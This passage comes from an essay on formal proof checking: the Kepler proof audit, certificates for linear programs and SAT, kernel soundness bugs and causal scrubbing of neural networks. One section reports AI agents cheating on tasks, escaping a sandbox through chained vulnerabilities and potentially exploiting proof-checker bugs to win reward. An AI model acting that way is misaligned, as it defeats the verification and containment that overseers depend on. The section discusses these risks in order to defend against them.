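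The two systems also defined plane graphs differently. In Isabelle, a plane graph was any graph the drawing program could produce, while the HOL Light proof defined planarity by a counting formula, as Gonthier had done. Hales had to prove in HOL Light that the two definitions were compatible.

### Auditing the result

Readers still need to know whether the team proved the right theorem. The formal statement describes a packing by the set $V$ of its balls' centres, with no two centres closer than 2. For every packing $V$, there is a number $c$ such that for every $r \ge 1$ the number of centres within distance $r$ of the origin is at most

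$$\frac{\pi r^3}{\sqrt{18}} + c\,r^2.$$

A ball of radius 1 has $1/r^3$ of the volume of a container of radius $r$. Dividing the formula by $r^3$ therefore gives the share of the container that the balls fill, which is at most $\pi/\sqrt{18} + c/r$. The second term allows for balls that stick out at the edge, and it approaches zero as the container grows. Hales was careful to keep volume out of the statement, so a reader has only a few elementary definitions to check. To help with that check, the team proved some familiar facts about the defined terms, such as that squaring the formal square root of a number gives the number back.

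Mark Adams, a member of the project, audited the proof. An auditor has to run the scripts and confirm that they produce the claimed theorem, read the definitions, look for unapproved axioms, and check that the proof assistant displays statements accurately. Adams thought that auditors should assume malicious intent, since somebody might exploit a flaw in the software to finish on time. That seems right for AI-written proofs too.

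Adams also recorded the elementary steps of a slightly weaker form of the conditional theorem and replayed them in HOL Zero, a separate proof assistant. Few other projects received this much scrutiny. In *Proof Auditing Formalised Mathematics* (2016), Adams complained that there was no accepted process for checking formalisations and little concern about this. Some of this checking has since become routine. For *An AI-Assisted Formalization of the Poincaré Conjecture* (2026), a tool called Comparator checked that the statement was the intended one and that the proof used only permitted axioms, and a second, independent kernel checked the proof. Somebody still has to write the reference statement that Comparator uses.

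In his retrospective, Hales calls the hand translation the weakest link in the project. He reports experiments suggesting that HOL Light could check the graph classification itself in about 3,000 hours, which would remove the need for the translation. He also thinks that the classification, the earliest part of the project, badly needs redoing. He designed the drawing program around 1993 without verification in mind, and it stores the same information several times, so the formal proof has to show repeatedly that the copies agree. He found it very unpleasant to prove things about a translation of a translation of a translation of this old program. He would also like software that generates the formal text from the mathematician's own text, because keeping the book and the scripts aligned took considerable effort.

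### The price and what it bought

The proof scripts are about half a million lines long, and Hales estimates that they took 20 work-years, or roughly one work-year for every fifteen pages of the blueprint, which is about 300 pages long. Checking the proof takes much less human work. Verifying the conditional theorem takes five hours from the scripts and about forty minutes from the recorded steps. The inequalities need thousands of processor-hours, but no human attention.

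The formal proof gave mathematicians an answer that the referees had been unable to give. *Is the human referee becoming expendable in mathematics?* (2014), a philosophy blog post, quotes and disputes Hales's remark to *New Scientist* that the referees' "opinion about the correctness of the proof no longer matters". Hales and colleagues write more cautiously in their paper that people still have to oversee a formal proof, but that only a small part of the job needs a specialist in the mathematics. An anonymous referee for the journal repeated all of the formal proof's verifications, as the team and Josef Urban had already done, and the journal took from November 2014 to December 2016 to accept the published version.

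The Kepler conjecture is stronger evidence than the four color theorem for premise 1, that people can trust a result whose search nobody has followed. Referees had been unable to verify the proof by reading it, and an independent check succeeded. The same premise applies to parts of the proof, since nobody needs to know how the solver found its multipliers or how Solovyev's program chose its splits.

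The evidence is limited, though, because the referees were already 99 per cent certain. The check removed only a small doubt, and nobody has had to rely on it to accept a result that seemed unlikely. The people who formalised the proof had also spent years rewriting it and understood it well, so nobody relied on the kernel alone.

AI systems can now do some of the work of producing a formal proof, as the Poincaré formalisation shows, so the labour required may be less of an obstacle than it looks. Producing the proof took almost all of the 20 work-years spent on the Kepler conjecture, and nobody would spend that long on one claim about an attention head, let alone on a thousand. As Adams did, people would still have to read the statement and its definitions and examine every place where one system accepts another's result without checking it.

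## Certificates, small checkers and what must still be trusted

The multipliers that an outside solver found for the linear programs in the Kepler proof are certificates. A certificate is data shipped with a result that lets a simple program confirm the result without repeating the search that found it. The simple program, the checker, takes a statement $s$ and some data $c$, always stops, and either accepts or rejects. It is sound if

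$$\mathrm{Check}(s,c)=\text{accept}\quad\Longrightarrow\quad s\ \text{is true}$$

for every statement and for any data at all, including data that somebody designed to fool it.

A proof on paper isn't a certificate in this sense, because its author relies on readers to fill the gaps, and two competent readers may disagree about whether the gaps can be filled. A log of a run isn't one either, because it records what the program reported, including any errors caused by bugs. Repeating the computation takes as much computing as the first run and repeats any mistake by the programmer.

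### Two multipliers and a point

Suppose someone wants to make $x + y$ as large as possible, subject to

$$x + 2y \le 4, \qquad 3x + y \le 6, \qquad x, y \ge 0.$$

A solver reports that the best value is 2.8. To show that nothing does better, it supplies the multipliers 2/5 and 1/5. The checker multiplies the first constraint by 2/5 and the second by 1/5, then adds them:

$$\tfrac{2}{5}(x+2y)+\tfrac{1}{5}(3x+y) \;=\; x+y \;\le\; \tfrac{2}{5}\cdot 4+\tfrac{1}{5}\cdot 6 \;=\; 2.8.$$

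Every allowed pair of values satisfies this inequality, so no pair has a sum above 2.8. To show that 2.8 is attainable, the solver supplies the point $(8/5, 6/5)$. The checker confirms that $8/5 + 12/5 = 4$, that $24/5 + 6/5 = 6$, and that the coordinates add up to $14/5$, which is 2.8.

The checker only multiplies and adds fractions. The argument is just as good whether the multipliers came from a textbook method, a language model or a lucky guess.

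Suppose the solver had swapped the multipliers. The sum would then be $\tfrac{7}{5}x + \tfrac{4}{5}y \le 3.2$. Since the coefficient of $y$ is below 1, the left side can be smaller than $x + y$, so the inequality does not prove that $x + y \le 3.2$. The checker rejects the certificate, even though $x + y$ never exceeds 3.2. A rejection means that the certificate is bad, but the statement may still be true.

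*Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) states the general test. Write the constraints as $Az \le b$, the quantity to bound as $g^\top z$, the claimed bound as $\beta$ and the multipliers as $\lambda$. The checker accepts if

$$\lambda \ge 0, \qquad \lambda^\top A = g^\top, \qquad \lambda^\top b \le \beta.$$

The multipliers cannot be negative because multiplying an inequality by a negative number reverses it. A similar test shows that a set of constraints has no solution. It requires multipliers that satisfy $\lambda \ge 0$, $\lambda^\top A = 0$ and $\lambda^\top b < 0$, which are called a Farkas certificate, after the Hungarian mathematician Gyula Farkas. For example, if we add the constraint $x + y \ge 3$, written as $-x - y \le -3$, the multipliers 2/5, 1/5 and 1 combine the three constraints into $0 \le -0.2$, which is false.

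Linear programs are unusually well suited to certificates. Whenever a linear program has an optimal value, there are multipliers that prove it is optimal, and the certificate needs only one number per constraint.

### Theorems as protected data, and proofs as files

The kernels of proof assistants grew out of two designs. Robin Milner's first proof checker, at Stanford in the early 1970s, filled the computer's memory with proofs. In its successor, Edinburgh LCF, Milner and his colleagues stored only the theorems. A theorem in LCF is a type of data that only the kernel can create. For example, one kernel function takes the theorems "A implies B" and "A" and returns the theorem "B". Search programs can produce a theorem only by calling the kernel's functions, so their bugs cannot create a false one. HOL Light and Isabelle work this way.

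The design has two drawbacks. The programming language has to enforce the rule that nothing else creates theorems, so the language becomes part of the trusted base, meaning everything that must be right for an accepted result to be true. The run also leaves no proof for a sceptic to check, so they can only run the scripts again.

Automath, which the Dutch mathematician N. G. de Bruijn began in 1967, represents a whole proof as a text that a program checks. Henk Barendregt later used the name "de Bruijn criterion" for the requirement that a proof assistant produce complete proofs that a small, independent program can check. A sceptic could then write the checking program personally. Lean and Rocq store such proofs, and Adams made part of the Kepler proof checkable in the same way by recording its steps and replaying them in HOL Zero.

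*The Equational Theories Project* (2025) shows how this arrangement works for a large number of claims. Its contributors took 4,694 simple algebraic laws and determined, for each ordered pair, whether the first implies the second, about 22 million questions in all. Some of the project's programs used outside theorem provers to find answers, then turned the provers' certificates into Lean proofs, which Lean's kernel checked.

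### Certificates from algorithms and solvers

An ordinary program can also supply a certificate with each answer. *Certifying Algorithms* (2011), by Ross McConnell, Kurt Mehlhorn, Stefan Näher and Pascal Schweitzer, surveys such programs. One example is from the software library LEDA, whose early test for whether a graph can be drawn without crossings sometimes wrongly answered no. The repaired version supplies a drawing when the answer is yes, and when the answer is no it supplies a part of the graph that is essentially either five points all joined to one another or three points each joined to the same three others. Neither can be drawn without crossings, and every graph that can't be drawn without crossings contains at least one of them. A user can check either answer without knowing how the test works.

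SAT solvers are a more demanding case. They take a formula made of "and", "or" and "not" and look for true-or-false values that make it true. If they find some, the values are the certificate. If none exist, the solver writes a proof log, which is a certificate despite its name because a checker can test every line. Take four conditions:

- *a* or *b*
- *a* or not *b*
- not *a* or *c*
- not *a* or not *c*

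The first line of the log could be "*a*". To test it, the checker sets *a* to false. The first condition then forces *b* to be true and the second forces it to be false, so *a* must be true. The last line of the log is a contradiction, which follows because, with *a* true, the third condition forces *c* to be true and the fourth forces it to be false. This proves that no values satisfy the conditions, and the checker didn't have to search for useful lines itself.

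Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016), in *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer*, used this method to determine whether every whole number can be coloured red or blue so that no three numbers with $a^2 + b^2 = c^2$ have the same colour. Ronald Graham had offered a prize for the answer. Each number becomes a true-or-false unknown, and each triple, such as 3, 4 and 5, adds the conditions that its members aren't all red and aren't all blue. A colouring exists for the numbers up to 7,824 but not for those up to 7,825. The computation took about two days on 800 processor cores and produced a proof log of almost 200 terabytes. Heule and colleagues published a compressed certificate of 68 gigabytes, from which anyone can reconstruct the full log with more computing.

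### Proof-carrying code

In *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997), the computer scientist George Necula applied the idea to software from unknown sources. Someone who installs such a program, for example an operating system extension, usually has to trust its author or restrict what it can do while it runs.

1. The recipient publishes a safety policy, for example that a program may read only certain parts of memory.
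2. The producer writes the program and a formal proof that it obeys the policy, and sends both.
3. The recipient's software reads the program and works out a formula that is true only if the program obeys the policy.
4. A small checker confirms that the proof is a proof of that formula. If so, the recipient runs the program.

If someone tampers with the program in transit, the recipient's software will compute a different formula, and the old proof will usually fail. If the proof still succeeds, the altered program is also safe. *BlockCert* (2025), which borrows the idea for parts of neural networks, states that the recipient does not need to trust the producer.

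Step 3 matters for mechanism claims because the recipient, rather than the producer, generates the statement to be checked. If an AI system sent a claim about an attention head together with its own formal statement of the claim, the recipient would have to examine both. A recipient who computed the statement from the network's weights would only have to trust the program that did so. But that program may be large. Andrew Appel, a son of Kenneth Appel, objected that Necula's recipients had to trust the long program that worked out the formula, and proposed a version that derived safety from a description of the processor and the rules of logic.

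### Neural network verifiers that produce proofs

A neural network verifier is a program that tries to prove a claim about a trained network's outputs, such as that small changes to an image never change the label. Many components of these networks output $\max(0, z)$, which is $z$ if $z$ is positive and zero otherwise. The calculation is linear in each case, so the verifier can split the problem into cases and use the method for linear programs on each one.

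Suppose a network takes an input $x$ between −1 and 1 and outputs $\max(0, x) + \max(0, -x)$, and the claim is that its output never reaches 1.1. If $x$ is at least 0, the output is $x$, so a violation would need both $x \le 1$ and $-x \le -1.1$. Adding these gives $0 \le -0.1$, which is false. If $x$ is at most 0, the output is $-x$, and adding the corresponding inequalities gives the same contradiction. The certificate is a tree with one split, and each branch ends in the multipliers for its two inequalities, 1 and 1. The checker confirms that the two cases cover every input and then adds the inequalities in each.

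*Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes proofs of this kind for real verifiers. The proof tree copies the verifier's search tree, with a Farkas certificate at the end of each branch. If the claim is false, the verifier can instead return an input that violates it, which anyone can check by running the network on it.

Proving the verifiers themselves correct would be nearly infeasible, because they are large libraries optimised for speed. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) instead proposes checking their proofs with a checker that is much simpler than the verifier and gives strong guarantees. Marabou, a well-known verifier, has produced proofs for some years, but *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) points out that its checker is part of Marabou, so a user still has to trust some of the same code. Researchers have since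 written a separate checker in a language that also let them prove it correct, the first of its kind for neural network verification.

*Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) describes a verifier that tries to keep proofs manageable by first building a smaller network whose possible behaviours include everything the original can do. The proof then has two parts, one showing that the smaller network covers the original and the other showing that the smaller network satisfies the property. Any verifier can establish the property on the smaller network, and the system starts to produce a proof only after the property is shown to hold. Some recent verifiers give probabilistic guarantees, which don't yet come with proofs that a separate program can check.

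These tools prove claims about outputs, but the method could extend to claims about mechanisms, because a verifier can in principle bound an activation the same way it bounds an output.

### What has to be right

Eigner, Süli and Hollós (2026) explain in *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* that search is separated from checking because a mistake by the program that finds a certificate can make the check fail but cannot make a false statement pass. The language model, the solver and the computing cluster therefore don't need to be trusted, but the following items do.

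- **The logic and its axioms.** If the axioms contradict each other, every statement has a proof. Users can also add axioms. Lean's `native_decide` command speeds up large calculations by compiling them and believing the answer, through an extra axiom. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) notes that this extends trust from the kernel to the entire compiler, and that known compiler bugs have led to proofs of false statements.
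- **The checker.** This includes every feature that its authors added for speed.
- **The formal statement and all the definitions it uses.** An accepted proof of a mistranslated statement establishes the mistranslation.
- **The arithmetic library.** Lean uses GMP, a widely used library for very large numbers. Lean (2026) now requires version 6.3.0 or newer, because bugs in earlier versions can in rare cases make Lean accept something false.
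- **The compiler and the runtime.** The compiler turns the checker's source code into machine instructions, and the runtime manages its memory.
- **The software that reports the verdict.** Before version 4.20.0, one of Lean's search commands could report success although the kernel had not approved a theorem.
- **The operating system and the hardware.**
- **The match between the data and the thing.** Someone has to make sure that the colouring problem became the right formula, or that the weights in the formal statement are those of the network people actually use.

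Which of these matters most depends on the certificate. A Lean proof relies on all of them. The linear-programming checker needs only arithmetic with fractions, so a reader could check a small case by hand and ignore nearly everything on the list except the statement.

### False theorems that kernels accepted

A soundness bug in a kernel lets someone prove a false statement. One is enough to make every statement provable, because any statement follows from a contradiction. The Isabelle developer Lawrence Paulson acknowledges in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a post on the blog Machine Logic, that people have found such bugs in Isabelle and many other proof assistants. Coq's developers keep a file of critical bugs that goes back to version 8.0.

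Rocq, formerly called Coq, has had repeated trouble with recursion. A "proof" that only referred to itself would prove anything, so Rocq has to reject recursive definitions that never finish. Its guard checker does this by testing that each recursive call works on a smaller piece of the input. According to Rocq's release notes, version 9.1, of September 2025, closed several loopholes, including one where the guard checker skipped some of the arguments. NIST's *CVE-2026-72705 Detail* (2026), an entry in the US government's database of software vulnerabilities, describes another, fixed in version 9.2. A recursive function could pass itself to a second recursive function, which then called it on something that wasn't smaller. This made it possible to prove a contradiction, and Rocq's command for listing a theorem's assumptions listed none for that proof.

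On 22 July 2026, Lean's developers fixed a kernel bug that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. According to Lean's notes, exploiting the bug required hostile code running in the same process as the kernel, and users of Comparator, the recommended tool for checking proofs from doubtful sources, were safe.

Three days later, Ramana Kumar published a disproof of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture is that repeatedly halving a positive whole number when it is even, and tripling it and adding one when it is odd, always leads to 1. Nobody has found an exception. Lean accepted the disproof, and so did nanoda, an independent checker. According to skybrian-links' *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a small proof of a contradiction on 28 July, and the developers pushed a fix one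 hour after his report. The kernel had failed to check some parts of certain nested data types. Comparator gave no protection this time. According to Lean's notes, nanoda had a different bug, and Kumar had shown that a single proof could exploit both.

In September 2026, Trail of Bits' *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* showed Lean appearing to accept a nonsensical proof of the theorem. The cause was a bug outside the kernel, in a low-level function that extracts pieces of text, and it affected every stable version up to 4.33.1. The security company had found the bug while trying out GPT-5.6 for code review.

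Version 4.34.0, released on 14 September, closed three more ways to derive a contradiction. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had found all three using the company's internal models.

- The kernel remembered which expressions it had found to be equal and combined these results. If it had matched A with B and B with C, it took A and C to match as well. But its test for equality is deliberately incomplete, so the answer could depend on the order of the questions. An OpenAI agent built two different exploits from this.
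- One check answered "no" in a situation where it should have rejected the input. nanoda made the same mistake.
- Lean counts how many references there are to each object in memory. On a computer with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory, an attacker could push a 32-bit counter past its limit and corrupt the object.

Most of these faults were in features that make a kernel faster or more expressive, such as stored results, rich data types and recursion. HOL Light's small kernel lacks most of these features, but it couldn't replay the Isabelle part of the Kepler proof. A smaller kernel is easier to trust, but it makes some proofs much longer or impractical to check.

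### When the prover will take any route to acceptance

All three September bugs required a deliberately constructed input, which an ordinary user would be very unlikely to produce by accident. For decades that was reassuring, because people who used proof assistants wanted their theorems to be true.

An AI system may exploit flaws in the checker if its developers reward it for each accepted proof, because an exploit earns the same reward as a proof. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$*, describe how, in July 2026, OpenAI ran agents on hacking tasks in an isolated environment. According to OpenAI, most agents cheated to get the answer to their task. They also escaped from the environment, which OpenAI had tested and validated, by chaining several previously unknown vulnerabilities, and about 700 of them attacked the company Hugging Face. Agents that can break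 out of a sandbox this way can probably exploit a proof checker too. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* recommends the strictest available verification wherever proofs serve as a training signal.

Soundness requires a checker to be right for any data, however it was produced. But a kernel's record under honest use is much weaker evidence of its reliability when the prover tries millions of candidates and keeps whatever passes. A bug that rarely causes errors with an honest prover could then be behind most of the accepted claims that are hard to prove honestly.

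Using several checkers helps less than it did for the four color theorem. The official kernel and nanoda shared a mistake in September, and in July a single file could exploit a different bug in each. Lean Kernel Arena now runs the same tests on many Lean checkers, written in languages from Rust and Haskell to the typesetting language TeX, and an exploit would have to get past all of them. But they aren't all independent, since lean4lean is derived directly from the official kernel and, according to Lean Kernel Arena, probably shares some of its bugs.

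A more basic precaution is to keep the prover's code away from the checker. The recipient writes the statement, fixes the permitted axioms, accepts the proof only as a data file, and checks it in a separate process. This helps but isn't enough. According to Lean's notes on the summer's fixes, some of the bugs worked only when hostile code was running alongside the kernel, but others still worked after the proof was exported to a file.

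For mechanism claims, it may be better if AI systems do not submit raw Lean proofs. Researchers could instead write a small checker for one kind of certificate, such as multipliers for linear programs, and prove once, in Lean or Rocq, that the checker is sound. AI systems would then submit only lists of numbers. An attacker would have to find a fault in a program that multiplies and adds, which offers far fewer opportunities than a language that lets users define new data types.

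Unlike the proof of the Kepler conjecture, the Collatz disproof was a formal proof of an unlikely result, and the right response was to doubt the kernel. People were suspicious because the Collatz conjecture had a long history of failed attempts and successful tests. The claim that one attention head in a language model copies the larger of two numbers has no comparable history, so a false proof of it would probably raise no suspicion.

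### Fetzer's objection

James Fetzer, a philosopher, argued in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988) that no proof can guarantee what a running program will do. If a proof's premises define an abstract machine, its conclusions are certain, but they are only about that machine. Reaching a conclusion about a physical computer requires the further premise that the computer behaves like the abstract machine, and only experience can support that premise. Fetzer agreed with De Millo, Lipton and Perlis that program verification could not deliver what it seemed to promise, but he thought they had the wrong reason, because the proof would still not be about the physical machine however many people read and discussed it.

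Ten computer scientists wrote an angry letter to *Communications of the ACM*, which had published the article. They complained that Fetzer was attacking a claim that researchers in the field did not make, since they knew their proofs relied on assumptions about the machine. The logician Jon Barwise accepted Fetzer's distinction but observed that it applies to all applied mathematics. An engineer's calculations concern a model of a bridge rather than the bridge itself, but they are still worth doing. Avra Cohn, who had worked on verifying a microprocessor called Viper, made a similar point in 1989. A proof relates one description to another, so it cannot directly cover a chip or its designer's intentions, which are not descriptions.

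To narrow the gap, William Bevier, Warren Hunt, J Moore and William Young at the company Computational Logic linked proofs about a programming language, an assembler and the design of a processor, so that a program's correctness depended on an assumption about how the processor's logic gates behave. That assumption is still empirical, as Fetzer said it must be, but it is much easier to test than the behaviour of a whole computer.

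Fetzer was right about the logic, and Barwise's reply seems to me to explain correctly what follows from it. Fetzer's argument does little to weaken a computer-checked proof of a mathematical theorem. The run of the checker is a physical event that could go wrong, but people can repeat it on other machines, and the theorem itself is not about any machine.

A claim about a neural network is more vulnerable to error because it concerns a program that runs on hardware. Many verifiers treat the network's calculations as exact, but a real network rounds its numbers. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020), Kai Jia and Martin Rinard constructed images that a network misclassified even though a verifier had proved that it could not. A certificate for a mechanism claim should therefore either account for rounding or leave a margin larger than the maximum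 rounding error.

### What certificates cannot do

Producing and checking a certificate can take more computation than the search itself. For *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016), researchers re-created the Pythagorean triples proof and checked it with a program that they had proved correct. The solver needed 508 processor-days. Converting its log into a more detailed format took another 871 and increased the log from 175 to 389 terabytes. The check took 2,608 processor-days, about five times as long as the search. The solver never used more than 237 megabytes of memory because it could delete intermediate results it no longer needed, but the log has to keep everything that a later step might need.

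Better file formats probably can't make every certificate short. Linear programs always have short certificates, but most computer scientists believe that some formulas without a solution have no short proof of that fact in any system. Proving properties of networks built from $\max(0, z)$ is equally hard in the worst case. Some true claims about neural networks therefore probably have no certificate small enough to store, even if an AI system has correctly worked out that they are true.

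A missing certificate also does not show that a claim is false. Kang and Kim describe an AI system that proposes candidates while a checker tests each one. An accepted candidate settles the question, but if the system gives up, it may have stopped too early. They prove that a better proposer cannot eliminate this problem. If no program can decide every question of a given type, any such system that always stops will give up on infinitely many questions that have a certificate. A more capable proposer only finds more certificates within the same budget.

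Kang and Kim's theorem doesn't apply when the search has a known limit, as with the two-number network, whose inputs a program can try one by one. A language model has too many inputs for that, so in practice a failed search leaves the question open there too.

A recipient can learn more by asking the AI system to look for counterexamples as well as proofs. If the claim is that an attention head always attends to the larger of two numbers, one pair for which it attends to the smaller would refute it, and the recipient can check that pair with a single run of the network. If the AI system finds neither a proof nor a counterexample, the recipient still doesn't know whether the claim is true.

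## Causal scrubbing: a mechanism claim stated formally enough to fail a test

A checker needs a formal statement, but most mechanism claims start out as a sentence or a diagram. *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), by a team at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes a way to turn such a claim into something a program can test. *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, by Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, gives the fullest account of the team's experiments.

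A claim about what an activation represents also implies which activations are interchangeable. If an attention head really finds the larger of two numbers and copies it to the output, its activation on 12 and 47 should work just as well when the input is 30 and 47, because the larger number is the same. Causal scrubbing makes all the swaps that a claim permits, in the same run, and measures how much worse the network performs.

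### Two graphs and a map

The method starts with a domain $D$, in practice a dataset, and a function $f$ that assigns a number to each input, usually the network's loss (a penalty for wrong answers). The behaviour to explain is the average of $f$ over $D$. A hypothesis about that behaviour has three parts.

- $G$ is the network's calculation as a graph. Each node is a computation, and arrows show which results feed into which. Researchers can rearrange the calculation, for example by splitting a sum into its terms, as long as $G$ still gives the same result as $f$ on every input in $D$.
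- $I$ is the interpretation, a simpler graph whose nodes compute things that a person can name, such as "the larger number".
- $m$ is a map that pairs each node of $I$ with a different node of $G$. If an arrow joins two nodes in $I$, an arrow must also join their partners in $G$.

Nodes of $G$ without a partner in $I$ are unimportant under the hypothesis.

The map only pairs nodes and doesn't specify how the network encodes a value, such as which activation stands for 47. The method therefore tests whether activations are interchangeable whenever the paired node of $I$ has the same value, which is a weaker claim than "this activation represents the larger number".

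Here is a network small enough to work through by hand. Its input is three bits, $a$, $b$ and $c$, each equally likely to be 0 or 1 and independent of the others. The right answer is 1 if $a$ and $b$ are both 1, and 0 otherwise, which is written $a \wedge b$. The network outputs

$$0.9\,(a \wedge b) + 0.1\,c,$$

and the loss is the squared difference between this output and the right answer. In $G$, one node computes $0.9\,(a \wedge b)$, another computes $0.1\,c$, and a last node adds them and compares the sum with the right answer. To claim that the network ignores $c$, a researcher would draw an interpretation with a node for "$a$ and $b$" and leave the node for $0.1\,c$ without a partner.

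### The algorithm

1. Draw a random input from the domain, called the reference, and keep its right answer.
2. Start at the last node of $G$ and look at each value that feeds into it.
3. If a value's node has a partner in $I$, draw another input at random from those on which the partner has the same value as on the reference. This input becomes the reference for everything that feeds into that value, and the procedure continues backwards from there.
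4. If the node has no partner, take its value from a completely random input. All the unimportant values that feed into one node share the same random input.
5. Once every route has reached the network's input, calculate forwards with the collected values and record the loss.
6. Repeat many times and average.

Suppose the reference is (1, 1, 0) and the hypothesis is that the network ignores $c$. The first node takes its value from another input in which $a$ and $b$ are both 1, so it still contributes 0.9. The second can take its value from any input. If that input is (0, 1, 1), the second node contributes 0.1, and the scrubbed network outputs 1 instead of the original 0.9.

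In a larger network, several later components may use the same activation for different purposes. Causal scrubbing therefore unfolds the graph into a tree, in which every route from input to output has its own copy of the calculation and can run on a different input. Chan and colleagues prove that the resulting assignment of inputs is as random as possible, provided that the values entering each node of the interpretation occur together as often as they do in ordinary data. The number of routes can grow exponentially with the size of the interpretation, so detailed hypotheses can take a lot of computation to test.

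The final score compares three losses:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{random}} - L_{\text{scrubbed}}}{L_{\text{random}} - L_{\text{original}}}.$$

$L_{\text{random}}$ is the loss after shuffling the network's outputs among the inputs. A score of 100 per cent means the scrubbed network does as well as the original, and 0 per cent means it does no better than the shuffled one. The score can go above 100 per cent or below zero, and Chan and colleagues caution against reading it as the fraction of the network that the hypothesis explains.

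### What the three-bit network shows

The original network is wrong by 0.1 whenever $c$ differs from the right answer, which happens half the time, so its loss is $0.5 \times 0.01 = 0.005$. Shuffling the outputs raises the loss to 0.3425.

| Hypothesis | Scrubbed loss | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Everything matters | 0.005 | 100% |
| Nothing matters | 0.3425 | 0% |
| Only $a$ matters | 0.23 | 33% |
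| $c$ is ignored | 0.005 | 100% |
| $c$ is ignored, and its two halves are separate | 0.00375 | 100.4% |

Under the hypothesis "only $a$ matters", the network's output can be replaced with its output on any input that has the same $a$. In a quarter of cases, $a$ is 1 and the new input has a different $b$, which gives an average loss of 0.905. The average loss in the other three quarters is 0.005, as before, so the overall average is 0.23. The low score shows that the hypothesis is false.

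The hypothesis that the network ignores $c$ gets a perfect score, although changing $c$ always changes the output by 0.1. Since $c$ is unrelated to the right answer, its contribution is noise, and replacing it with the contribution from another input leaves the average loss unchanged. Passing the test shows that the network does not use $c$ to get a low loss, but not that $c$ has no effect on the output.

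A researcher who cares about the output could treat the network's own output as the right answer, so that any change counts as an error. The original loss would then be 0, the scrubbed loss 0.005, and the score 98.4 per cent. The claim would fail, but so narrowly that many readers would count it as a pass.

A score also depends on the domain. If the dataset contained only inputs with $a = b$, "only $a$ matters" would recover 100 per cent of the loss, because any input with the same $a$ would have the same $b$.

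The example also helps explain why the method resamples activations instead of setting them to zero. Setting the $0.1\,c$ term to zero lowers the loss from 0.005 to 0.0025, so the ablated network outperforms the original. Setting the term to its average of 0.05 has the same effect. Redwood Research argues that the test should check whether a component carries no relevant information, whereas removing the component produces a slightly different network. In one of its hypothetical cases, a network trained to cope with missing parts normally uses component M2 but has a backup. Setting M2 to zero could trigger the backup, so M2 would look useless. Giving M2 an activation from another input keeps it active but uninformative, and performance drops as it should.

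The hypothesis that everything matters always scores 100 per cent because it permits no swaps, so the score can rank two hypotheses only if they are about equally specific. Chan and colleagues had no settled way to measure or reward specificity.

### Balanced parentheses

The first study tested a small network that decides whether a sequence of up to 40 parentheses is balanced. The network has three layers with two attention heads each, and it got 99.99 per cent of the test sequences right. The team had already worked out by hand how they thought it did this.

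One way to solve the task is to read from right to left, going up one step for each `)` and down one for each `(`. The sequence is balanced if the height ends at zero and never falls below zero. For example, `())(` has equal numbers of each symbol, but the height falls below zero at the first step. According to the hypothesis, two heads output the result of a count test, which passes if the sequence has equal numbers of each symbol and starts with `(`. A third head outputs the result of the height test. These heads use the output of a first-layer head, which computes, for each position, the share of parentheses from there to the end that are open.

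The steps below use a loss that grows when the network is confident and wrong.

| Hypothesis | Loss | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Network unchanged | 0.0003 | 100% |
| Outputs shuffled | 4.30 | 0% |
| Two heads report equal numbers, a third reports height | 0.52 | 88% |
| The two heads also check the first symbol | 0.30 | 93% |
| They get this from the first-layer head and the first symbol | 0.55 | 88% |
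| The first-layer head writes the share in one fixed direction | 0.53 | 88% |
| The third head tests height separately at each position | 0.97 | 77% |
| The same, with a corrected account of the first-layer head | 0.68 | 84% |
| All of the refined claims together | 1.22 | 72% |

In the fifth row, suppose the reference is `(())`. For one of the two heads, the algorithm draws another sequence that passes the count test, such as `()()`, and then a separate sequence for each thing that feeds into that head. The first-layer head's contribution must come from a sequence that passes the count test, such as `(()())`. The information about the first symbol can come from any sequence that starts with `(`, even one that fails the count test, such as `((((`. The full hypothesis in the last row combines up to 51 inputs in one run, including one for each of the 42 positions that the third head reads.

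Most of the scores fell as the hypotheses became more detailed, because more detail permits more swaps and each swap can expose a mistake. The team took this to mean that their account was roughly right but missed some routes through the network and described some features inaccurately.

But the scores are hard to interpret in other ways. The first hypothesis left out the check on the first symbol and still scored 88 per cent, so the team could not have detected the omission from the score alone. When they replaced the first-layer head's contribution to the two count heads with its activation on a random sequence, they still recovered 84 per cent. Their entire account of that contribution therefore added only four percentage points.

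The full hypothesis's loss of 1.22 is also worse than a reader would probably expect from "72 per cent recovered". About 26 per cent of the sequences were balanced, so a program that ignored its input and always gave a 26 per cent chance of "balanced" would have a loss of about 0.57. The comparison is a little unfair, because scrubbing keeps the network's high confidence in its answers and this loss penalizes confident mistakes heavily. The scrubbed network still got 82 per cent of sequences right, against 74 per cent for always answering "unbalanced".

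One refinement made the hypothesis more specific and raised the score from 77 to 84 per cent. The third head signals a failure if any single position looks wrong, so a stray error signal in one of the sampled inputs can produce the wrong answer. The refinement split the information at each position into four parts and drew each part from a different sequence, which diluted the stray signals. Chan and colleagues judged the improvement illegitimate.

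### Induction in a small language model

The second study was about induction, a language model's tendency to complete a repeated phrase. If "Dursley" has appeared earlier in a text and the model reaches "Durs" again, it predicts "ley". The model had only two layers of eight attention heads each between the input and the output scores.

An attention head gives each position a query, which describes what to look for, and a key, which describes what the position offers. The head attends to positions whose keys match the query and passes on a third quantity, the value, from those positions. On the standard account of induction, a head in the first layer copies each token (a word or word fragment) to the next position. At the second "Durs", an induction head in the second layer attends to the first "ley", because the token before it was "Durs", and copies it.

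The domain was web text ending in a token after which induction often helps, though not necessarily in every example. On these texts the model's loss was 0.160. It rose to 0.213 when the two induction heads ran on unrelated text, leaving a difference of 0.053 for the hypotheses to explain.

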